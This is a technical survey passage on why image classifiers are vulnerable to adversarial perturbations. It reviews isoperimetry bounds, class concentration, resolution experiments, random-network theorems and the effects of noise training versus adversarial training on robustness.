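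1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either gets this image wrong already or changes its answer within a Euclidean distance ε. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π.) The proof maps Gaussian noise onto the cube and applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The part of the cube that is further than ε from all other labels has a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), and no more than U times that volume can be the probability of landing there.

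U is the highest value of the class's probability density anywhere in the cube. It is 1 if the class is random noise spread evenly over the cube. In that case, 99.3% of the class's images are either already misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image with another label, whatever the dimension. For comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 for CIFAR-10.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the class becomes less spread out. If its pixel values evenly fill a range 0.9 wide instead of 1, the volume in 3,072 dimensions falls to 0.9³⁰⁷², U rises to about 10¹⁴¹, and the theorem guarantees nothing below a distance of about 10. For the maximum norm, the formula guarantees nothing at the usual limit of 8/255, even if U is 1.

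If the images of a class lie on a thin surface inside the cube, the class has zero volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding slight random noise gives the class some volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. This works in principle but does not give useful numbers. With noise 0.1 wide in every pixel, U is only guaranteed to be at most 10³⁰⁷². If U is that high, the theorem gives no information for distances below about 47.

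### Enlarged digits

The hypercube bound for Euclidean distance doesn't contain n, but U, the ceiling on the density, usually changes with n. Shafahi and colleagues examined this by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness grows by exactly a factor of b. Enlarging an image turns an attack of length ε into one of length bε, and averaging each block turns an attack of length bε back into one of length at most ε. A classifier for either size can therefore be used for the other without losing robustness. The Euclidean length of the images also grows by a factor of b, so the required change per pixel stays the same. U rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

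Networks with ordinary training did not reach this ideal, and those trained on larger copies were much easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks came close to it. The perturbations needed to fool them doubled in length when the digits were enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56, and doubled again at 112 by 112. The extra weakness of the ordinary networks must therefore come from training rather than the dimension of the data.

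Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Both problems have ten classes and about 3,100 dimensions. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that photographs are more varied than digits, which would lower U and tighten the limit on every classifier. The comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, that photographs are harder to learn. The researchers conclude that the limits for real images are unknown because nobody knows the images' distribution.

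### Classes confined to tiny volumes

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects to all such arguments on the grounds that natural images may not be typical points. These arguments show that most points of a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but if natural images lie near the center of their region, this does not explain why a small change moves them across the edge.

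*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turned this objection into two theorems. The first shows that robustness requires at least one class to be concentrated in a small part of the input space. Scale that space, which has n dimensions, so that all images fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier withstands perturbations of length up to ε on all but a share δ of the data, then at least one class has all but a share δ of its images in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). This is because the robust images of a class lie more than ε inside the region with that label, and removing an outer layer of thickness ε leaves at most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that fraction is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

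Pal and colleagues call such classes concentrated, meaning confined to a tiny volume. The term is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, but the inevitability theorems exclude distributions confined in this way. Because people recognize photographs reliably despite small changes, Pal and colleagues infer that the classes of natural images are probably confined in this way.

The second theorem also requires the classes to be separated, because two classes could be confined to the same tiny region. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its images in its own set, and at most a share γ of its images within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier exists that withstands perturbations of length ε on all but a share δ + γ of the data. It gives a class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, except where these neighborhoods overlap.

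One of their examples shows how the older bounds fail. On a sphere of radius 1, the first class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed point, with all distances from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at the fixed point, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for spheres guarantees nothing. A flat boundary along the edge of the first class separates the two classes perfectly, and a perturbation of length 0.01 can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across it. In many dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, too far from the boundary for such a perturbation to move it across.

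This does not contradict the 2018 theorems, which remain true for spread-out data. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, and training may not find it. They do construct one for data that lie close to a few low-dimensional flat subspaces, but measurements are needed to tell whether photographs satisfy their conditions.

*It Is All About Data* describes several earlier methods that estimate the concentration of a real dataset and use it to derive a limit on the robustness of any classifier. Three studies of this kind, published between 2019 and 2022, used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each dataset contains small images of a single size, so the studies could not show how concentration changes with dimension.

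### The same images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, varied the dimension n while keeping the content fixed. They shrank every image in three collections of large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, so n ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

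First they estimated how much of the cube each class occupies. For each class, they computed the volume of a box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which the class varies. This requires more images than dimensions, so they used lower resolutions, from 32 to 96 pixels, and produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. They report λ, defined so that the volume is e^(−λn).

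λ increased in every class, which made the volume shrink even faster than the exponential rate in n that a constant λ would give. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the volume of a typical box fell from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ to about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. The averages for the other two collections rose from 0.82 to 2.27 and from 1.28 to 2.70.

With these values, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) has a density ceiling of at least e^(λn), so the guarantee applies only when πγ is at least about λ, where γ = ε²/n is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. With λ = 0.80, γ must be about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image into uniform gray. The attacks on these networks mostly needed a γ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³.

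The volume estimates are rough because each class has only a few hundred to a few thousand original images, and altered copies of them don't show the full variety of the class. The true class may extend well beyond the box. But for the bound to guarantee anything at γ = 10⁻⁴, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, less than 1/2000 of the lowest estimate, and errors in the method are unlikely to be that large.

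A small volume satisfies only the first of Pal and colleagues' conditions. The box around a whole collection was also tiny, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31 for VegSeed. Much of the confinement therefore reflects features that all the images share, such as similar values in neighboring pixels. The boxes for single classes were smaller still, and the difference grew at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation between classes practically impossible to measure. Their results therefore remove the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable, but they do not show that a robust classifier exists.

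They then attacked 192 networks, covering every combination of four designs, four defense settings (none, JPEG compression, denoising or adversarial training), four resolutions and three image collections. Each network processed images of only one resolution. They ran PGD with no effective limit on perturbation size and stopped at the first misclassification. For each network, they reported the MSE sufficient to cause errors on 90% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack.

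The required MSE fell as resolution increased, with few exceptions. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension grows, although the theorems meant to explain this do not apply.

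One of the four designs uses an image encoder, CLIP, that always receives images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so a higher resolution adds detail without enlarging the network's input. The required MSE still fell at higher resolution, for example by a factor of 6.5 for the undefended version on Food-30. The dimension of the network's input therefore cannot be the cause of this drop, at least for these networks.

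Forcing one particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, required an MSE 3.5 to 3.8 times as high at 64 pixels and 2.3 to 3.9 times as high at 400, averaged over the possible labels. The researchers extended Shafahi and colleagues' proof to this case and showed that the relative increase in MSE shrinks to zero as n grows, provided every label keeps a fixed share of the cube. The ratio fell steadily on Food-30, which is consistent with this result. But the extended proof relies on the same density ceiling, so it guarantees as little for these images as the original.

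### Change per pixel or total length

Whether attacks became easier depends on the measure. The Euclidean distance used in the rest of this subject is the square root of n times the MSE. As images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, n grows 39-fold and √n grows 6.25-fold, so the Euclidean length of the required perturbation shrinks only if the MSE falls by more than a factor of 39. The table converts some of the results.

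| Network and images | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Length at 64 | Length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with denoising, VegSeed | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.76 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.93 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| MobileNet without defense, Food-30 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet without defense, ResynthDB | 6.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 0.60 |
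| MobileNet without defense, ResynthDB | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the first row, an attacker needs a perturbation three times as long at the higher resolution, but each pixel changes by only half as much. Among the non-CLIP networks, the required length grew for all 12 trained on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it grew for the four EfficientNets, shrank for seven of the eight MobileNets and ResNet-50s, and stayed the same for the eighth. Only those seven became easier to fool as measured by both length and change per pixel. Telling image generators apart probably depends on faint traces in fine detail, which a small perturbation can imitate or erase. The lengths for networks with JPEG compression or denoising may be too high, since these defenses can keep a gradient-based search from finding shorter perturbations.

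Neither measure is simply right, but each can be compared with its value for a flat boundary. If a network has a flat boundary and tolerates the same Gaussian noise per pixel at both resolutions, the flat-boundary formula gives the same adversarial distance at both. The required MSE then falls 39-fold, although the network is no more sensitive to noise of a given σ. Most of the measured declines are smaller than this.

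The enlarged digits give the other reference point, a constant MSE. A classifier for images of 256 by 256 pixels could average every block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 by 64. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so the combined classifier would be about as robust per pixel as the small network, and about as accurate. On Food-30, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet-50 took an MSE of 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels but only 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ at 256. The higher dimension did not force this loss of robustness. The larger networks were usually more accurate on clean images, possibly because they used fine detail that is easy to alter.

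## Explanations that locate the gap in the network

Since the theorems about data guarantee so little for real images, several researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the networks instead. The simplest case is an untrained network with random weights. Its outputs do not depend on any dataset, so if a small change to the input reverses them, neither the images nor the training can be the cause.

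### Why one step along the gradient is enough

If the n weights of a linear classifier are independent Gaussian values with variance 1/n, a common scale at the start of training, the weight vector w has length close to 1. For a fixed image x, the output w·x is then Gaussian with standard deviation ‖x‖/√n. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so it is also typically about ‖x‖/√n.

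This quantity is the root mean square of the pixel values, or about 0.5 for a photograph of medium brightness. For half of all random linear classifiers, a perturbation of length 0.34 or less is therefore enough to change the answer on such a CIFAR-10 image, which has a length of about 28. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 color values, a perturbation of length 0.34 changes each by about one and a half gray levels out of 255.

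A random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to a fixed image, just as random noise is almost perpendicular to the direction of the nearest error. The image therefore lies very close to the plane w·x = 0 compared with its own length, but random noise has to be about as long as the image before it is likely to change the sign of the output.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this reasoning to networks with a hidden layer of k units. The output is

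f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k,

where each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, each wᵢ is a random weight vector as above, and ψ is the function that each unit applies to its input. They scale the image to length √n, so that every wᵢ·x is of order 1. The random signs mostly cancel, which keeps the output at order 1 too, and the gradient also has a length of order 1.

The proof also has to show that the gradient stays nearly the same as the image moves. If ψ is smooth, moving the image a distance t changes the gradient by only about t/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear over any distance much shorter than √n. A single gradient step of constant length, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, reverses the output's sign. Since ‖x‖ = √n, this length is again about ‖x‖/√n.

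### Which random networks the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In most random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, the gradient does not become small anywhere near the image, even though many units output zero. Following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, therefore reverses the sign of the network's output.

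Later work removed the restriction on shape. Bubeck and colleagues allowed wide hidden layers in networks with two layers of weights, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covered any fixed number of layers. Its proof tracks how a small ball of inputs spreads through the network, and depends on the narrowest layers, which limit how many dimensions the ball can occupy afterwards. The constant in front of ‖x‖/√n may grow exponentially with depth. The paper also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of n computes an almost constant function, so perturbing the input does not reverse the output's sign.

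Montanari and Wu (2022) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that exponentially wide networks are not safer, a question Bubeck and colleagues had left open. They showed that the network is almost linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work, rather than in every direction around the image. This weaker requirement also let them cover many more types of unit.

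Convolutional networks are harder to analyze because they reuse the same few weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) splits the input into spatial frequencies, since a convolution acts on each frequency separately, and bounds how much each layer can amplify each frequency. It proves that a single gradient step reverses the sign of the network's output with probability at least 95%. An earlier theorem for convolutional networks showed only that adversarial examples exist, and at a greater distance from the input.

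| Theorem | Networks with random weights | Limits on width | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer far narrower than the one before | many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU or smooth units | less than exponential in n; for ReLU, also above about n(ln n)² | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
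| Montanari and Wu | fixed depth, very general units | none from above | one gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, fixed depth, smooth units but not ReLU | number of channels may not grow much between layers | one gradient step |

In general, an attacker can't expect to succeed with a perturbation much shorter than ‖x‖/√n, because a random linear classifier typically withstands perturbations that small.

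Unlike the theorems about data, these theorems apply to any fixed input, so they hold even for tasks on which a robust classifier exists. They also explain why attacks are fast. In an almost linear network, the gradient at the input gives the attacker a direction that leads to a nearby error. Isoperimetry can show that errors are close to most inputs, but, as Montanari and Wu point out, it doesn't explain why an attacker finds them so easily among thousands of directions.

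### Gradients that grow with the input dimension

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues had already used random weights to study how vulnerability changes with image size. They doubted that the data were the cause, because neighboring pixels become more alike at higher resolution and extra detail should make classification easier.

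The effect of a maximum-norm attack depends on the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected this sum to grow in proportion to n, the number of inputs, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth to √n. A unit with n inputs usually starts with weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps its output at the same scale whatever n is. The absolute values of these weights add up to about n × 1/√n = √n. Weights that shrank like 1/n would stop the growth, but in a deep network the signal would then die out before reaching the output.

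The same result holds for deep networks because the layer widths cancel out. In a fully connected ReLU network with hidden layers of widths h₁, h₂ and so on, h₁h₂… paths connect each input value to each output. Each path contributes 1/(n·h₁h₂…) on average to the squared slope, so the total is 1/n, whatever the widths and number of layers. The typical slope is therefore 1/√n, and the sum of n slopes is again about √n. The proof extends to convolutional networks, but not to networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

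Despite this growth, the change needed per pixel shrinks as n increases, while the Euclidean distance r stays roughly constant, as in the theorems above. This is because the squares of the n slopes sum to a constant.

To test whether this holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the sum of the slopes still grew in proportion to √n, a factor of eight from the smallest images to the largest. PGD attacks limited to a fifth of a gray level per color value also changed more labels on larger images. The label changes matter because multiplying a network's outputs by a constant raises the slopes of the loss without changing any decision.

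Copied pixels contain no new information, and accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. Adversarial training reduced the growth in vulnerability with image size, and strong enough adversarial training removed it, although accuracy then began to fall. On real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness than they did on shrunken copies. This agrees with the resolution experiments described earlier, in which higher dimension did not necessarily reduce robustness.

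Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, the slopes decreased on the training images but increased on the test images, and the difference grew like √n. They suggest that networks may return to something like their initial behavior away from their training points. If so, properties of random weights might persist through training.

### Compressed features

Comparing a network's robustness to random noise with its robustness to worst-case perturbations does not show whether a better classifier could withstand much larger worst-case perturbations. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore compared networks under attack with the best possible classifier under attack in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. In their examples, the best classifier withstands random perturbations of length about n and worst-case perturbations of length about √n, while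 the network withstands random perturbations of length about √n and worst-case perturbations of constant length. The two kinds of robustness differ by a factor of √n for both classifiers, as they do for linear models, so they argue that this gap cannot explain why networks are so fragile.

One example from Gao and colleagues uses 2ⁿ data points. Each is x = Az, where z is a list of n signs, each +1 or −1, and A is an n by n matrix of independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 1. A point's class is the last sign in z. Reversing only that sign moves the point by twice the last column of A, a distance of about 2√n. Gao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any two points of opposite classes are at least some constant times √n apart. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point therefore withstands any perturbation up to half that distance.

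Suppose a network with only linear layers outputs exactly the last sign for every data point. Its output cannot depend on the other n − 1 signs, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to the corresponding columns of A. In n dimensions this leaves a single direction, q. The two classes differ by a vector of length 2√n, but only the component of that vector along q affects the network's output.

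The QR factorization gives the length of this part. It writes A as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The last column of Q is q, and the bottom right entry of R, R_nn, is the length of the last column of A along q. R_nn is the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian number, so it is typically below 1 however large n is. An attacker can change the label by moving the point slightly more than R_nn along q. The whole column has length √n, so the network has about 1/√n of the best possible robustness.

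Gao and colleagues call this loss feature compression, an idea that goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019). The example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The outputs at all 2ⁿ points completely determine a linear function, so no training method could have found a more robust network that meets the assumption. The nearest-point classifier is not linear. The example therefore shows how much robustness a linear rule can lose on this task, but not whether a trained nonlinear network would lose as much.

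They checked the prediction by training linear networks with 3,000 hidden units at n = 12. They multiplied every column of A except the last by 5, which does not affect R_nn but means that the nearest point of the other class almost always differs only in the last sign. Of 50 runs, 20 classified all the training data correctly, and in 18 of these the weights pointed roughly in the predicted direction. For those 18 runs, the predicted average robustness was 0.328 of the best possible, and the trained weights gave 0.3645.

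The agreement is good, but it excludes the runs in which training produced different weights. In one such run, the predicted value was 0.07, but the value computed from the weights was 0.78. A network can classify every point correctly without producing the exact outputs that the theorem assumes. The tests also covered only dimensions 7 to 17, over which 1/√n falls from 0.38 to 0.24, so they provide little evidence about growth with n.

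For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare the straight line from an image to the nearest image of the other class with the path an attacker takes by following the gradient. Along the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line, while the attacker gets a rate equal to the gradient's full length. If the gradient has a similar length everywhere, the length of the attacker's path is therefore the length of the line times the average cosine. This is correct, but it restates the problem, because it does not explain why training produces such small cosines.

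Their measurements on ordinary images show much less compression than 1/√n. They turned five handwritten 7s into 1s by erasing a stroke, and took half the size of that change as the best possible robustness. The perturbations that fooled a convolutional network were 25% to 82% of that benchmark, whereas 1/√n is under 4% for MNIST. For four ImageNet photographs of spaniels, the benchmark was half the distance to the closest photograph of an Afghan hound, and the attack needed 6% to 8% of it. Here 1/√n is below 0.3%. This benchmark probably overstates the best possible robustness, because a picture much closer to the spaniel could pass for a hound. However, the attacks may have missed shorter perturbations, which would make the true percentages lower.

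A related explanation applies to compressible networks, which could be made smaller with little loss, for example by removing units. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues show in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that compressibility can create a few highly sensitive directions inside the network, which attackers can exploit.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

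Salvatore and colleagues attribute the gap to the opposite of compression, arguing that networks confidently accept far too many inputs as members of a class.

Their figure of about 3,060 dimensions, for images grown from random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted them, is a participation ratio. This measure takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along perpendicular directions and computes

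(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is n if the images vary equally in all n directions and 1 if they vary in only one. A second estimate, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbors, was at least 500 for the ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. For ImageNet, the participation ratio of an ordinary ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

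A simple calculation strengthens the earlier concern that the images might keep the dimension of the noise they started from. A finite sample slightly underestimates the participation ratio. For N images of pure random noise in n dimensions, the estimate is about n/(1 + n/N). With the million images that Salvatore and colleagues used, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet. Their results for ordinary networks almost exactly match these values, which they would have measured without running the search.

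The distances they report support this. For the networks with the highest dimensions, the squared distance between the starting noise and the final image is close to zero, while the total variance of the noise is 256, so the final images are nearly all starting noise. For the class regions of lowest dimension, found in robust networks, the squared distance is about 600, so little of the starting noise can remain.

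A control experiment is also ambiguous. Salvatore and colleagues generated one set of images that CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, would match with "a photo of a bedroom", and another that it would match with a string of gibberish. The two sets had practically the same dimension. They take this as evidence that CLIP accepts a vast range of images for any text, but one would expect the same result if the dimension came from the noise.

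Even an accurate dimension would not determine how much space a class region fills. Shrinking every image's deviation from the sample average a hundredfold would leave the participation ratio unchanged, but in 3,072 dimensions it would reduce the volume by a factor of 10⁶¹⁴⁴. Salvatore and colleagues do not measure volume directly. Their simplified model matches an estimated volume, but only by treating the class region as a solid ellipsoid.

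Strictly speaking, the region has full dimension in every network. If a network's output is continuous and it is more than 90% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident throughout some small ball around that image, and a ball extends in all n directions. The same applies to people, who still recognize a cat through faint noise. The figure of 3,060 describes everything a network accepts, while the figure of 20 describes a collection of clean photographs, which is only a small part of what a person would accept.

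In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues restarted the search from photographs and found that the distances to the region for trucks were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them. They did not measure the dimension of the new images, which would have been the relevant test, so the earlier objection about the starting noise still applies to their correlation between dimension and robustness.

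For a few classes in the most robust networks, the search turned random noise into recognizable horses, dogs and deer, while the images it produced with ordinary networks still looked like noise. This finding does not depend on the estimates of dimension. The gradients of robust networks evidently point towards visible features of the class.

### From random weights to trained networks

The random-weight theorems describe nearly all settings of the weights, but training does not choose among them at random. Training tends to make the output large compared with the gradient on the training images, which moves the decision boundary away from them. Adversarial training starts from the same kind of random weights and produces networks that withstand much larger perturbations, so neither a network's architecture nor its initial weights make it permanently fragile. The theorems also concern changes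 in a network's answer rather than errors, because an untrained network's answers are unrelated to the correct labels.

They can still explain trained networks if training leaves them nearly linear around each image. Whether it does is an open question, according to Bartlett and colleagues. The √n growth persisted in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, and Fawzi and colleagues measured nearly flat boundaries. Both results support the idea. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long, although the hidden layers all had the same width and so did not meet the conditions of their theorem.

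Other evidence counts against a purely linear account. One gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random network, but on trained networks projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps, is more effective than a single step. Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear explanation does not easily account for this. Bubeck and colleagues point out that some adversarially trained networks resist one-step attacks but still fail against multi-step attacks. In those networks, the gradient at the original image must be a poor guide to the nearest error.

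Some theorems cover trained weights, but only under restrictive conditions. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, who proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained to a perfect fit are not robust if the number of training examples is at most about √n, where n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that limit is about 55 images, and the actual training set has 50,000.

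## What training on noise and training on attacks each improve

Training networks on noise or on attacks, then measuring their robustness to both, tests how closely the two kinds of robustness are connected. If they were a single property, either kind of training would improve both. Adversarial training usually does, though it lowers accuracy on clean images. Noise training makes networks more accurate under noise, but its effect on robustness to attacks ranges from large to none. Much of that variation comes from how strong the attacks are relative to the training noise.

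### Results on common corruptions

Ford and colleagues expected training on noise and training on attacks to each help against both kinds of perturbation, because when the decision boundary is flat, the error rate under noise depends on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. In 2019 they tested this on a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, which applies 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, to test images at five levels of severity.

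The ImageNet experiments used Inception v3, a standard network of the time. Noise training with σ up to 0.4 raised its average accuracy on corrupted photographs from 45.0% to 52.6% and lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 75.9% to 74.2%. The average covers the 11 corruptions that could be run, excluding Gaussian noise itself. Two of the 11 are other kinds of pixel noise, and these account for about two thirds of the gain. On the other nine, average accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%.

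On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues could compare both training methods:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

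Both methods raised average accuracy despite large losses on some corruptions. Noise training reduced accuracy on 8 of the 15 corruptions, and its average rose only because the gains on a few others, mainly noise and glass blur, were so large. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on 7. It raised accuracy on three kinds of blur and slightly lowered it on two. Stronger noise training, with σ up to 0.4, lowered the average to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

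Even the gains against noise can depend on small details. The noise-trained Inception v3 classified 57% of photographs correctly under the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% when Ford and colleagues used the published version of the benchmark, which stores the noisy photographs as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference. The network had apparently adapted to the exact statistics of the training noise, which compression alters.

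Ford and colleagues also attacked the networks with PGD. Noise training made them moderately more robust, and adversarial training helped more.

### Coarse patterns and fine detail

The frequencies a corruption affects help explain which gains transfer. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form broad patterns, such as a gradual change from bright sky to dark ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as texture and sharp edges. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues tested networks by adding individual waves to images. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

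Training on Gaussian noise affects mainly fine detail, although the noise has the same average energy in every wave. Most waves have a high frequency. In a 32 by 32 image, the waves with at most four cycles in each direction make up 8% of the total, so they receive only 8% of the noise energy. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail but leaves broad patterns visible. A network trained on noise therefore learns to rely on the broad patterns.

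Blur also removes fine detail, as *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out, so a network that relies less on detail should handle both noise and blur better. Fog and low contrast alter the broad patterns that such a network depends on. Low contrast may also cause trouble because it brings every image closer to uniform gray. This shrinks the differences between classes, and both training methods teach a network to ignore small differences.

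Yin and colleagues found that training on random low-frequency perturbations reduced accuracy on foggy images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports better results from training on a varied mixture of image alterations, including added waves. This greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's sensitivity to single waves at all frequencies, so robustness at high frequencies can improve without a loss at low ones. However, fog is more complicated than a single wave, and resistance to single waves does not guarantee resistance to fog.

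### Robustness on training images and on new images

Networks trained with noise often still make errors under the same noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but it classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%.

This limits how well training on noise can protect against attacks on new images. If the network misclassifies more than 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.15, a flat boundary would put an error within 0.35 of the image. In another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had noise error rates of at least 0.1%. With a flat boundary, each of those images would have an error within 0.31.

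Training on noise may protect better against attacks when there is more training data. Kindermans and Staats removed most errors under attack by training on noise, but they used 66 million drawings, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

### Attacks much stronger than the training noise

Sutton and colleagues concluded that training on noise hardly reduces vulnerability to attack and greatly lowers accuracy. They retrained their small two-class CIFAR-10 networks with random values of up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 (σ of about 0.06, 0.29 and 0.58) added to or subtracted from each color value. The table shows their test results averaged over nine pairs of classes.

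| σ of the training noise | Accuracy on clean images | Images with a successful attack | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.29 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 0.58 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Accuracy falls a lot only with the two stronger noises, and the way they added noise probably contributed. Almost all of their noise vectors had nearly the same length, so the networks trained on heavily altered images and were then tested on clean ones. Ford and colleagues varied σ, so their networks also trained on nearly clean images. They also used much larger networks.

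The high share of successful attacks is weak evidence about whether noise training moved the boundary. Sutton and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the label at any length up to 5, so a network could become several times as robust and attacks would still succeed on nearly every image. If the boundary were flat and at distance 5, the error rate would be about 2 in 10¹⁸ even under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.58, and no noise training could be expected to achieve that.

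The flat-boundary formula puts different experiments on a common scale by expressing the attack's strength in standard deviations of the training noise. For attacks with a maximum-norm limit, the table compares the largest shift an attack can cause in a linear classifier's output with the typical shift from noise, assuming the weights have a random direction.

| Experiment | σ of the training noise | Attack limit | Attack strength in standard deviations | Error rate needed to withstand it |
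|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindermans and Staats | 0.08 | length 0.15 | 1.9 | 3% |
| Sutton and colleagues, strongest noise | 0.58 | length 5 | 8.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
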